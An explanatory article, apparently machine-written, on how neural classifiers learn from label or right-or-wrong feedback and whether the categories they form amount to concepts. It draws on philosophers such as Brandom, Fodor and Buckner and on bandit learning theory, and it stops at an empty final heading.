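# Learned Categories and Understood Concepts in Neural Classifiers Trained on Feedback

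## How a classifier learns from feedback, and what categories and concepts are

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and researchers have built others to look for cancer in X-ray scans. A neural classifier uses an artificial neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the network instead of writing the sorting rule themselves. They run it on many examples, and a training procedure compares each output with the correct one and adjusts the weights slightly. After enough rounds, most of the outputs are right, often on inputs not used in training.

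A classifier trained on feedback learns only from signals about which outputs are correct. It never receives a definition of a class or a reason for putting something in it. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a network that succeeds has acquired categories, concepts, or only an ability to give the right answers. People are sometimes in a similar position. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, which introduced a standard mathematical model of learning from examples, Valiant (1984) pointed out that people learn to recognize familiar objects such as tables but find it hard to state the procedure they use.

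### One image through a small network

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces classification with a grayscale image of two by two pixels. The arithmetic is the same as for a full photograph, but short enough to fit on a page. Suppose the four brightness values are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the image shows a cat, and the possible classes are cat, car and frog.

The textbook's first network connects pixels directly to classes. Most networks have one or more hidden layers in between, which are rows of units that are neither input nor output. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero. For example, this network could have two hidden units. If the first has weights 2, −1, 1 and 0 and a bias of −0.5, its total is 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the second has weights −1, 2, 0 and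 1 and a bias of −0.2, its total is −0.2, which becomes 0. The pair (1.5, 0) is the image's representation, the pattern of activations that an input produces in the hidden layers. The network computes its answer from this pair alone, so two different images that produce the same pair get the same answer.

The hidden layer would add nothing without an activation function, a step such as replacing negative totals with zero. Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025) explain in their Stanford course that without this step, two layers of multiplying and adding are equivalent to one. The network in their slides has 3,072 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten classes, and they describe the hidden units as templates that the classes share.

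The last layer computes a score for each class from the hidden units. The second unit is zero here, so only the weights on the first unit matter. If those weights are 2 for cat, 3 for car and −1 for frog, with biases of 0.2, 0.6 and −0.2, the scores are 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog, the same as in a worked example from UC Davis (2019).

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and then divides each result by their sum. Cat gets 0.13, car 0.87 and frog about 0.001. The class with the highest score always gets the highest probability, so the network's answer is "car", which is wrong.

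### How an error changes the weights

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network's answer was, usually the cross-entropy loss. For a single example, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. Here the network gave cat 0.13, so the loss with natural logarithms is −ln 0.13, or 2.04. The UC Davis slides print 0.89, which is the base-10 value. If the network had given cat 0.87, the loss would have been 0.14, and at 0.99 it would have been 0.01. The loss reaches zero only when the correct class gets a probability of 1, which no finite set of weights can produce.

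To compute the correction, the training procedure takes the network's probability for each class and subtracts the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The resulting error is −0.87 for cat, +0.87 for car and nearly 0 for frog. Each weight in the last layer then changes in the opposite direction to its class's error, in proportion to the activation that passed through it. With a step size of 0.1, the weight from the first hidden unit to cat rises from 2 to 2.13, and the weight from the same unit to car falls from 3 to 2.87. If the biases shift in the same way, the probability of cat for this image rises from 0.13 to 0.21. Notes from the University of Toronto explain that the correction vanishes when the network's probability equals the target, so training pushes the probabilities towards the targets.

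Backpropagation then continues the calculation backwards into the hidden layer. The first hidden unit had raised the score for car more than the score for cat, so backpropagation lowers the weights that feed it, and lowers the weight on the brightest pixel most. Training repeats this over many examples, usually in several passes through the whole collection. A hidden unit ends up responding to whatever patterns in the examples so far have helped reduce the loss, whether or not a person would recognize them as features of cats.

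### What the feedback contains

The example used label feedback, which gives the correct class of each training example. Right-or-wrong feedback gives only whether the learner's chosen class was correct. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) describes a protocol in which, each round, an example arrives, the algorithm predicts a class, and it then observes whether the prediction was correct but not the true label. If the learner classified the four-pixel cat as a car, it would learn only that this was wrong, and both cat and frog would remain possible. *Beyond Bandit Feedback in Online Multiclass Classification* (2021) notes that with more than two classes, a mistake does not identify the true label. Learning takes longer as a result.

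Neither kind of feedback contains a definition or a reason. Even in the richer kind, the training procedure receives "cat" only as a list of three numbers, (1, 0, 0), with a 1 in the place that stands for cats. Engineers keep the word itself in a separate table for their own use. Swapping the entries for "cat" and "frog" in that table would not change how any weight develops.

### Which things belong, and what makes them belong

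Logicians have long distinguished a class's extension, the set of things that belong to it, from its intension, which is what makes them belong or, in older terms, the attributes that the idea implies. For a triangle, these attributes include having three lines and three angles, and the angles adding up to two right angles. Bealer's *Intensional entities* uses a long-used example from philosophy to show the difference. Every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out the same set. They are still different concepts, because it is necessarily true that creatures with kidneys have kidneys, but it is not necessarily true that creatures with hearts have kidneys.

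Label feedback conveys only part of an extension, because it marks thousands of things as in or out and leaves the rest unmarked. A learner therefore faces more uncertainty than the heart-and-kidney case suggests. Rules that agree on every training item may differ only in intension, or they may also differ in extension and classify new items differently.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a small example of the second sort in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also larger. Shape, the number of white pixels, and the corner the object was in would therefore each sort the training pictures perfectly. A person would go by shape, but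 the network learned to go by corner. It did very well on new pictures that kept the old arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers put stars and moons in other places.

Nothing in the pictures or the labels favored shape over position, and Geirhos and colleagues say the network could not have inferred the difference. It would therefore be unfair to call this a failure to learn from the data. The network learned position because of its architecture. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned this rule. The loss function probably also helps such a rule persist. Once the network uses the corners to give the correct class a probability close to 1, the errors are close to zero, and almost no correction is left to move the weights towards shape.

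### "Concept" in learning theory

In a computer science paper, the phrase "learns concepts" may mean very little. For Valiant, a learner has learned a concept once it has worked out, without outside programming, a program that recognizes the concept's instances. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, treats a concept as a set of possible inputs. Its first example is "medium build" in men, defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet. These ranges form a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner sees men's measurements, each marked as medium build or not, and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses all those marked medium build.

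They prove that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough to get, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rectangle that errs on at most a fraction ε of men, whatever the distribution of heights and weights. For an error of at most 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, that comes to 351 men. The learner ends up with four numbers that define the rectangle. It has no information about what build has to do with clothes or health, and it could not combine "medium build" with "elderly" to describe anyone. In everyday use and in most philosophy, having a concept involves some further ability of this kind, though which one is disputed. The theorists use "concept" to mean something close to "extension", which works well for proving theorems and causes problems only when someone quotes a theorem about sets as a result about understanding.

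The guarantee also applies only to men drawn from the same population as the examples, because the error is the chance of a mistake on such a man.

### Accuracy on familiar and on shifted data

Accuracy is the fraction of a classifier's answers that are correct. Engineers care about it more than the loss, but they cannot easily train on it directly, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every answer unchanged and so gives the training procedure no direction for adjusting that weight. They measure accuracy after training on a test set of examples kept out of the training. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes that *Dive into Deep Learning* uses for practice, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

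Researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test items, so the two sets share the same regularities. Accuracy on such familiar data shows that the network has done more than memorize, but it doesn't show which of the three rules for stars and moons the network learned, since the corners are as informative in the test pictures as they were in training. To tell the rules apart, a researcher needs shifted data, which differ from the training data in some systematic way. A rule that counts white pixels fails if the objects vary in size at random, and the position rule fails if they can appear in any corner. A shifted test can expose only a rule that depends on what the researcher varied, so a high score does not rule out the others.

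Shape, size and position in these pictures are latent variables, which are properties of the observed thing that determine the pixels. The learner receives only the pixels. Standard training doesn't require the hidden layers to match anything a person would name, so whether a network represents a particular latent variable is an open question in each case.

Position is also a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the correct class in the training data but is not what the class is meant to be about. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers from before 2020 that relied on grass in the same way, so they recognized cows in pastures but missed them on beaches. The researcher, or the people who will use the classifier, decide what the class is meant to be about, so no one could tell from the training data alone that corners were the wrong thing to learn. If someone had wanted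 a corner detector and used stars and moons as markers, shape would have been the shortcut.

### Three questions about a trained network

It helps to ask three separate questions about a trained classifier, because a single accuracy figure tends to blur them together. The first is whether the network discriminates, meaning that its outputs reliably differ between the classes. Test accuracy measures this for data like the test data.

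Another question is whether the classifier has a category, meaning a grouping whose members it treats alike in both its outputs and its internal states, and which it extends to new members. The star-and-moon network shows why good discrimination is not enough to establish this. Its outputs sorted new pictures into two groups, but each group corresponded to a pair of corners, so if the network had a category, it was not "star".

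The last and most contested question is whether the network has a concept, which is a category that also meets some further condition, such as playing a role in inference or being able to combine with other concepts. Can feedback on right and wrong answers alone produce a concept, and what would count as evidence that it had?

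## What would count as having a concept

Philosophers debated this question about animals before they debated it about neural networks. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, recounts one such exchange. In 1976 Herrnstein and two colleagues reported that pigeons could reliably tell photographs with trees from photographs without them, and took this as evidence that the birds had the concept of a tree. Allen and Hauser replied in 1991 that a person could learn to sort distributors from other car engine parts by their family resemblance in shape, and nobody would want to say on that basis alone that the person has the concept of a distributor. This person, who sorts correctly without knowing what a distributor is for, is in much the same position as a classifier trained on feedback.

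### Responding and inferring

The American philosopher Robert Brandom has an influential account of what such a sorter lacks. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, he compares a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things with a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. Both respond reliably to things of one kind, so in a thin sense both classify. But a piece of iron does too, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others. If reliable response were enough for having a concept, the iron would have one.

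The parrot lacks the ability to make inferences, which Brandom, following the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, considers necessary for having a concept. To grasp a concept is to know in practice what follows from applying it and what applying it follows from. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's colored". On this view, nobody can have only one concept, because grasping a concept partly consists in mastering its links to others.

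On the view in Brandom's *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015), having a concept involves being answerable for what one says. Brandom describes reasoning as a social practice in which people keep score of one another's claims. Anyone who makes a claim takes on a commitment, and others may ask what entitles her to it. Suppose a speaker says that the yacht *John B.* is in the harbor. A listener who believes that every yacht in the harbor is a sloop will also hold the speaker to the claim that the *John B.* is a sloop, whether or not the speaker knows that it is.

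The small network that misclassified a cat as a car falls well short of this standard. Softmax forces any set of labels to compete for probability, so the fact that a higher probability for cat means a lower total for car and frog doesn't show that the network treats them as incompatible. If engineers had named the outputs "red", "round" and "striped", the network would still have had to trade them off, although a ball can be all three. The network also has no output for "animal", so it has no way to draw that conclusion from "cat".

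### What one parrot could do

Nelson accepts that having a concept requires inference and argues that a real parrot, Alex, met this requirement. Irene Pepperberg studied Alex, an African gray, for thirty years and reports that he learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colors, five shapes and quantities up to six. Nelson thinks the color labels prove little. Alex could name an object's color or its shape, whichever he was asked for, but neither answer follows from the other.

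Numbers are different because, as the logician Gottlob Frege argued, "How many?" has no answer until it is clear what to count. The same deck is one pack and many cards. To say how many red things were on a tray, Alex therefore had to connect a number with another concept, "red thing on the tray". In early tests, he labeled the number of objects in sets of up to six with 78.9 percent accuracy.

Pepperberg then reversed the question by mixing groups of different sizes on one tray and asking what color the group of a given number was. Alex had no training on this task, and he was right 87.9 percent of the time. The reversal matters because some young children can answer "How many marbles?" but fail when asked to hand over a particular number of marbles. They can apply the number word without grasping what follows from it. When asked "What color is five?" about a tray with no group of five,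 Alex began to answer "none", a word that nobody had directly taught him.

Pepperberg's controls were imperfect. She tried hiding the objects from the examiner in a box, but the birds lost interest, so she relied on mixing the questions and on listeners who could not see the object. Inadvertent cues still seem an unlikely explanation, because Alex had to produce a particular word, whereas the horse Clever Hans only had to stop tapping when his questioner relaxed. Whether Alex was inferring is less clear. A skeptic could say that he answered the color question by making two discriminations in a row, first finding the group of five and then naming its color. Anyone who counts this as inference should also count it as inference when an image network trained on only one kind of question answers both.

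Other critics think the demand itself excludes too much. Griffin, in *Brandom and the brutes*, argues that the inferential theory need not be restricted to language users. *The Nonlinguistic Mind* adds that if having concepts required language, it would be hard to explain how any creature acquired its first ones. The thesis also cites crows and amazon parrots that pass a test of abstract relations. The bird sees a pair of items that are alike or unlike, and must pick another pair related in the same way.

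Newen and Bartels take an intermediate position in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (2007), looking for criteria that some animals could meet but that require more than sorting. *Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* explains that, on their view, the parrot Alex would have the concept "green" only if he could both pick out green things and represent green as a color. A classifier would need something similar, such as an internal grouping of cats and frogs as animals that excludes cars.

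### Which inferences matter

A more hostile reply is that having a concept is not a matter of making inferences. In *Brandom's Burdens*, a review of Brandom's book, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore ask which inferences a person must master to have a concept. Brandom counts the step from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon" as part of grasping lightning and thunder. But thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, and everyone is ignorant of countless facts of that sort. Fodor and Lepore write that only God would have any concepts if having one meant mastering all of them.

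Brandom answers that mastery of a concept comes in degrees, and that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does. Fodor and Lepore reply that this does not explain what makes it the same concept for both people. They would say instead that the metallurgist knows more about tellurium.

They also object that inferences don't combine the way concepts do. People can understand endless new phrases because the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words. But a British naturalist may infer "endangered" from "red squirrel" without inferring it from "red" or from "squirrel". So if the inferences were the meaning, it would be a mystery how anyone understands a new phrase.

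Their alternative is that having the concept of a dog means being able to think about dogs as such. This avoids choosing among inferences, but it is of little use to someone with a trained network and a set of test images, because it specifies no outward sign of such thinking.

### Fodor's five conditions

Fodor had given more to work with in his book *Concepts* (1998). Stainton and Viger (2000) list the five constraints that he puts on any theory of the subject:

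- Concepts are particular things in the mind, and they act as causes and effects there.
- Things in the world fall under them.
- They are parts of thoughts and of one another, and the content of the whole comes from the parts.
- People learn quite a lot of them.
- They are public, so two people can have the very same concept.

The condition about parts has the most elaborate argument behind it. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022), which turns most of the list into tests for image networks, repeats an example from Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "rabbits" stands for the same thing in both premises, and a close resemblance between two representations would not be enough. This is a difficulty for a network because every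 picture of a rabbit produces slightly different activations, and something has to treat all those patterns as one type.

Fodor also held that having one concept never requires having another, which is the opposite of Brandom's view. On Fodor's account, the parrot that fails to infer "colored" from "red" could still have the concept of red if it has an inner state that stands for red, helps to cause the squawk, and can combine with other such states.

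Fodor's account of learning is less secure. In 1975 he argued that learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and checking it, so the learner must already have an inner language in which to state the hypothesis. By 1998 he described acquiring a concept as becoming "locked", by a lawful connection, to the property the concept expresses. Stainton and Viger doubt that any account of acquisition could satisfy all his commitments.

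Locking nevertheless describes feedback training rather well. The procedure adjusts weights until a response reliably occurs with a property, without using an explicit hypothesis. But feedback can lock a network to an unintended property just as easily, as it did with the corners in the star-and-moon pictures.

### A criterion that needs no mind

Fodor's conditions assume that concepts are in a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts his kind of view with another tradition, which treats concepts as abilities rather than things in the head. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, adapts this second view to deep neural networks, which have many hidden layers. He calls the resulting criterion undemanding because it does not assume mental states or consciousness.

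Räz's account of having a concept has two parts, which correspond to extension and intension. For the extension, a network must recognize at least some of the things that fall under the concept, through patterns of activation in its hidden or output layers. For the intension, or meaning, it must represent some of the concept's inferential relations, for example that a cat is an animal, has four legs and a head, and usually has fur. Räz considers both parts relevant, so correctly labeling every cat would not by itself show that a network has the concept.

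Räz finds the evidence from features shared by several classes most promising. A network that learns to tell cats, dogs and cows apart may develop a single response to fur that helps it with both cats and dogs, and a response to horns that helps only with cows. One network trained to recognize scenes came to respond to airplanes, although they were not one of its classes, because they helped it identify airfields and hangars. Räz concludes that such networks may be able to represent relations between concepts, and so may acquire information that goes beyond extensions.

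This standard is modest, but it is not clear that a shared feature meets it. A classifier calculates from fur to cat, while the relations in Räz's example run from cat to fur, since something that is a cat probably has fur. A network could use fur as evidence for cats without being able to infer anything from being told that an unseen animal is a cat. Räz's criterion also requires "some" inferential relations without specifying how many, so Fodor and Lepore's question about which ones matter still arises in a milder form.

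Paternoster, drawing on psychology, gives a similar account in which having a concept involves both inference and reference to things in the world, but he asks for more. One of his four requirements is off-line processing, which is usually taken to mean using a concept when nothing it applies to is present. For example, while the sun is shining, a person can wonder what to do if it rains. An ordinary image classifier would fail this requirement because it computes only from the image it is given.

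### How a convolutional network abstracts

Before asking about inference, one can ask how a machine could form general ideas from particular examples. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner approaches this question through an old puzzle about triangles. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this, and he and David Hume proposed instead that people reason about triangles by letting particular ones stand in for the rest. This requires the mind to choose suitable examples, an ability Hume could only attribute to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

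Buckner's solution treats a category as a region in a space. Each image is a point, and images that look alike are close together. A chair seen from the front may be closer to a table than to the same chair seen from behind. Much of this trouble comes from size, position and rotation, which engineers call nuisance variables because they change the image without changing what it shows. They leave the categories tangled together, like several sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and a classifier has to flatten the sheets to separate them.

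Deep convolutional networks do this, he argues, by repeating a short sequence of operations:

1. A small filter passes over the whole image and responds wherever it meets a certain feature, such as a vertical edge.
2. A threshold removes weak responses.
3. A pooling unit takes the responses from several neighboring places and passes on only the largest, a step called max-pooling.

Suppose an edge produces neighboring responses of 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Pooling passes on the largest, 0.9. If the edge moves one place to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.1, and pooling passes on 0.9 again. The next layer therefore registers an edge in roughly this area, regardless of its exact position. Pooling over filters for edges at different angles has the same effect for orientation. The next filters can then detect angles made of edges, and later ones can detect shapes made of angles. After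 enough layers, the network's representations of chairs seen from different sides are close together, and the final layer can separate them from those of tables.

Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. He defines abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given range of classification tasks, one form of representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks. Feedback determines which variation the network learns to tolerate, and no one has to define a chair. When he wrote, the best networks found chairs in a standard collection of cluttered photographs with 50 to 70 percent accuracy, and chairs were the hardest of the collection's twenty classes.

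Buckner cites a 2016 analysis by Hong and colleagues, who found that details such as position and size were easiest to recover from the network's deepest layers. This suggests that the network doesn't categorize by discarding those details. Buckner uses the finding to answer Hume. If the details are still available, related networks can run the process in reverse and generate new chairs in particular poses, so no magical faculty is needed to pick the examples.

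Buckner's argument supports the claim that networks have categories. He says he is not trying to show that they have concepts in Frege's sense, which would require agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. Even for categories, his argument does not establish that a network has the right one. A grass detector built from filters and pooling also tolerates changes of size and position, so a network that identifies cows by detecting pasture is abstracting in this sense just as well as one that detects the cows themselves.

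### Objects that nobody labeled

The chairs in those photographs had labels, but López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes* (2020), considers categories that arise in networks without labels for them. Researchers trained networks on labels for whole scenes, such as "kitchen" or "bedroom", and found single hidden units that responded to beds, cars or trees. They compared outlines that people had drawn around objects with the parts of each image that most activated a unit. Other people then said what those parts had in common, without a list of categories to choose from.

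López-Rubio argues that the engineers cannot have built these categories into the networks. The same design and training method produced a unit for tables when the images showed kitchens, for beds when they showed bedrooms, and for trees when they showed parks. He concludes that many visual categories are not arbitrary, since a network can learn them without any information from people about the objects. He also concludes that these categories don't depend on grammar, because the networks don't process language.

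López-Rubio supports this with experiments on networks that generate images. In a network that produced conference rooms, about 20 of the 512 units in a layer were responsible for curtains. As researchers switched these units off one at a time, fewer curtains appeared, while other objects remained as common as before. When researchers activated the units for doors in an area of sky, usually no door appeared, and he takes this to mean that an object's surroundings are part of the category. These results show that the units affect what the network produces and don't merely respond. But the generators learned from unlabeled images, so the results cannot be applied directly to classifiers trained on feedback.

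The claim that the categories are natural is also weaker than it sounds. People chose kitchens and bedrooms as the scenes to tell apart, and researchers looked for units that matched objects people had already outlined. López-Rubio defines a natural visual category as one whose associated concept is useful for human thinking. A unit that reliably separated kitchens from bedrooms by an unnamed pattern would not qualify, however much the network relied on it. Even a good match doesn't settle what a unit means, since, as Räz notes, a picture of a plane is also a picture of a tube with wings. López-Rubio adopts Buckner's modest notion of a concept and leaves more demanding ones aside.

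Whether networks discover categories or construct them is still an open question. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) examined what five papers assume about it. He classified three as treating learned representations as constructions that depend on the model, and none as treating them as structures that exist independently in nature. One person selected and classified the papers, so the count is weak evidence about the field. Culcu also points to a useful test. If networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should find the same ones. López-Rubio reports some agreement of this kind. Such agreement would support his view of categories, but it would not meet Brandom's standard for having a concept, since two networks can find the same pattern without drawing any conclusions from it.

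### An observation for each criterion

None of these positions requires a learner to state its rule. Even Brandom describes grasping a concept as practical know-how. An accurate statement of the rule would still be good evidence that the learner has the concept, because others could check the learner's reasons against its answers. The table lists what a researcher could look for under each criterion.

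| Criterion | Where it comes from | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new cases | Buckner's abstraction; Fodor's condition that things fall under concepts | The network still sorts correctly when size, position or background no longer goes with the class |
| Readable representation | The extension part of Räz's criterion; López-Rubio's object units | A small classifier trained on the hidden activations can pick out the concept, including in kinds of example it has not seen |
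| Causal use | Fodor's condition that concepts act as causes | Removing the concept from the activations changes the answers that should depend on it and leaves the others alone |
| Combination | Fodor's condition that concepts are parts of one another | After training on plain stars and striped moons, the network correctly identifies a striped star as both striped and a star |
| Inference | Brandom; the meaning part of Räz's criterion | Told only that something is scarlet, the system accepts "colored" and rejects "green" without training on those answers |
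| Rule statement | Not strictly required by any of them; closest to Brandom's giving of reasons | The learner states a rule that correctly predicts its own answers on new items, including its mistakes |

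## What right-or-wrong feedback tells a learner

With two classes, a learner told that its guess is wrong can infer the right answer. If a spam filter guesses "spam" and the guess is wrong, the email was ordinary mail. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) notes that label feedback and right-or-wrong feedback are the same in this case. With K classes, a wrong guess rules out one class and leaves K − 1.

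Information theory measures how much feedback tells a learner in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If there are 1,000 equally likely classes, the correct label carries about 10 bits, almost 900 times as much as a right-or-wrong verdict on one guess. The verdict carries only about 0.011 bits on average because the learner could already predict "wrong" with 99.9 percent confidence.

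Researchers study right-or-wrong feedback, even though it is less informative than the correct label, because it is often easier to collect and is sometimes the only kind available. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, point out that a person can answer "Is this an image of a horse?" much faster than they can pick the right label from a long list. They also imagine a drug trial in which each patient responds to exactly one of several drugs. Doctors see whether the drug they tried worked, but if it failed, they don't learn which one would have worked.

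### How the two updates differ

When the small network described earlier mistook a cat for a car, label feedback pushed the scores for cat, car and frog by (0.87, −0.87, −0.001). These values are the one-hot label, (1, 0, 0) for a cat, minus the network's probabilities, (0.13, 0.87, 0.001).

Under right-or-wrong feedback, the training procedure doesn't have the list (1, 0, 0). The simplest method that works without it, REINFORCE, has three steps:

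1. The network draws a guess at random according to its own probabilities, so it guesses "cat" 13 percent of the time.
2. It receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The procedure takes the one-hot list for the guessed class, subtracts the probabilities, multiplies the result by the reward, and pushes the scores by that amount.

The network is updated only when it guesses right, and that update equals the label update because the guessed class is the correct class. It guesses right with probability p_y, the probability it currently gives to the correct class y, so the average update is the label update multiplied by p_y. For the cat, that is 0.13 × (0.87, −0.87, −0.001), or about (0.11, −0.11, −0.0001).

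Calculus gives the same result. The expected reward is p_y, and raising the score of class j changes p_y at a rate of p_y(1 − p_j) if j is the correct class and −p_y p_j if it isn't. Label feedback instead increases the logarithm of p_y. The slope of log p_y is the slope of p_y divided by p_y, so the factor p_y cancels.

Suppose a network starts by giving each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001. Label feedback pushes the correct class's score up by 0.999 on every image. With rewards, 999 guesses in 1,000 are wrong and change nothing, so the average push is about 0.001. Making the steps 1,000 times larger would bring the average up to that of label feedback, but each right guess would then move the scores 1,000 times as far as a label does.

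| Probability of the correct class | Push on its score from label feedback | Average push from a reward of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Label feedback changes the network most on the images it gets most wrong. Reward feedback changes it most on images it gets right about half the time, and very little on images it nearly always gets wrong. Engineers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward, so that a wrong guess counts as slightly negative and lowers the score of the guessed class. This makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average, which still includes the factor p_y, the probability the network gives the correct class.

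Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, observed the effect on ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, once on the labels and once with REINFORCE. The network improved steadily when trained on the labels, but with REINFORCE it started from low success rates and made no meaningful progress, even with a very large number of guesses per image.

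The remedy is to divide the summed updates from the right guesses on an image by the number of right guesses, where REINFORCE divides by the number of all guesses. With N guesses per image, the average update becomes the label update times 1 − (1 − p_y)^N, which is the chance that at least one guess is right. For p_y = 0.001, that is 0.016 with 16 guesses and 0.63 with 1,000. With enough guesses, the network closely tracked the label-trained one, so the right guesses evidently contained the necessary information and REINFORCE had made poor use of it. But 1,000 guesses per image is a lot of feedback, and a person could supply the label in less time than it would take to judge them all.

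If a network can get every training image right, labels and rewards have the same best solution. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this is because the logarithm of p_y is highest where p_y is highest. The best solutions differ when images are ambiguous. Suppose 70 percent of a set of indistinguishable blurry pictures show cats and the rest show frogs. The network does best with label feedback by giving cat a probability of 0.7, but with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it should always answer "cat", which means giving cat a probability of 1.

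*SanSi* (2026), which presents a model that chooses among given options, says that a right-or-wrong reward "trains the answer, not the probability". It proposes subtracting from each reward the probability that the model gave to its answer, so that confident mistakes are penalized more than hesitant ones. In three runs, models trained this way got 71.6 to 71.7 percent of answers right, compared with 71.3 to 72.6 percent with supervised training. Their probabilities also matched their success rates slightly better in all three runs. Without such a correction, a reward-trained classifier's probability of 0.99 may be a poor guide to how often it is right.

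### What learning theory guarantees

A learner can also avoid the small factor by turning right guesses into labels. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2014), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, analyze the simplest way to do this. The learner guesses uniformly at random on every example, discards the examples it guessed wrong, and trains an ordinary learner on the rest, using the right guesses as labels. Each example is kept with probability 1/K whatever its class, so the kept examples are a fair sample of the originals. If the learner guessed some classes more often than others, it would keep too many examples of those classes.

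If an ordinary learner needs m labeled examples for a task with K classes, a learner told only whether each guess is right or wrong provably needs at most about 3K × m guesses. A task with 1,000 classes that takes 10,000 labels would take at most about 30 million guesses. The 3 is a safety margin, since 10 million random guesses would produce 10,000 right ones on average. The proof assumes a finite number of classes and examples drawn independently from one source. It does not assume that any of the rules available to the learner fits the examples perfectly.

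So with finitely many classes, anything learnable from labels is also learnable from right-or-wrong feedback, given enough examples. "Learnable" is used here in Valiant's sense, which concerns accuracy on new examples from the same source. This definition leaves open whether even correct labels determine which rule the learner ends up with.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) extends this equivalence to tasks where an example can have several correct labels, as long as a learner that is given labels sees all the correct ones. If it sees only one, right-or-wrong feedback can be more informative. In the paper's example there are three labels. Under all but one of the possible rules, label 1 is correct for every input, together with either 2 or 3, depending on the input. Under the remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If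 a teacher gives one correct label per input and never happens to give 1, the learner can't tell which kind of rule is true. With right-or-wrong feedback, the learner can find out by guessing 1 once. It can then avoid further mistakes by always answering 1 if that guess was right, or always answering 2 if it was wrong.

Counting the mistakes a learner makes along the way also measures the effect of poorer feedback. Filmus and colleagues consider an adversary that picks the examples one at a time, while the learner guesses each label and tries to minimize its worst-case number of mistakes. They prove that right-or-wrong feedback multiplies the lowest achievable number by at most a constant times K, and that for some sets of rules the increase is that large. The result assumes that one of the learner's rules fits every example and that the learner may guess at random. For learners that can't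 use randomness, the worst-case factor is K log K.

The full factor of K is often avoidable. In the work that began with the horse question, Hanneke, Meng and colleagues show that the number of examples needed depends on how many alternative labels the possible rules leave open at each input, added up over the inputs. If the rules allow only two labels for any particular input, the price is small even with 1,000 classes overall. Their algorithm takes advantage of this by narrowing the options in stages:

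- It first guesses among all K labels and uses the right guesses to learn a shortlist of about K/2 labels for each input.
- It then guesses only within the shortlists, where it is right about twice as often, and learns shortlists half as long.
- It repeats this until one label is left, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 classes.

This result holds up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that examples are drawn independently, that each has one correct label, and that at least one rule in the learner's set labels every example correctly.

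If no rule is perfect, theorists measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* shows that with a finite set of rules and K classes, the best achievable regret after T rounds is roughly either the number of rules plus √T or √(KT), whichever is smaller. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 classes and a million rounds, these come to 2,000 and about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the number of classes hardly matters for a set of rules this small. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024) explains that lower regret is possible because each example has a single correct label, while in a general bandit problem every choice may have its own payoff.

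A neural network's weights can express far more than 1,000 rules, so the network would normally fall under the more demanding case. These theorems also describe the best possible algorithms or specially designed ones, so they don't guarantee that a network trained by small changes to its weights will do as well.

### Digits learned from rewards alone

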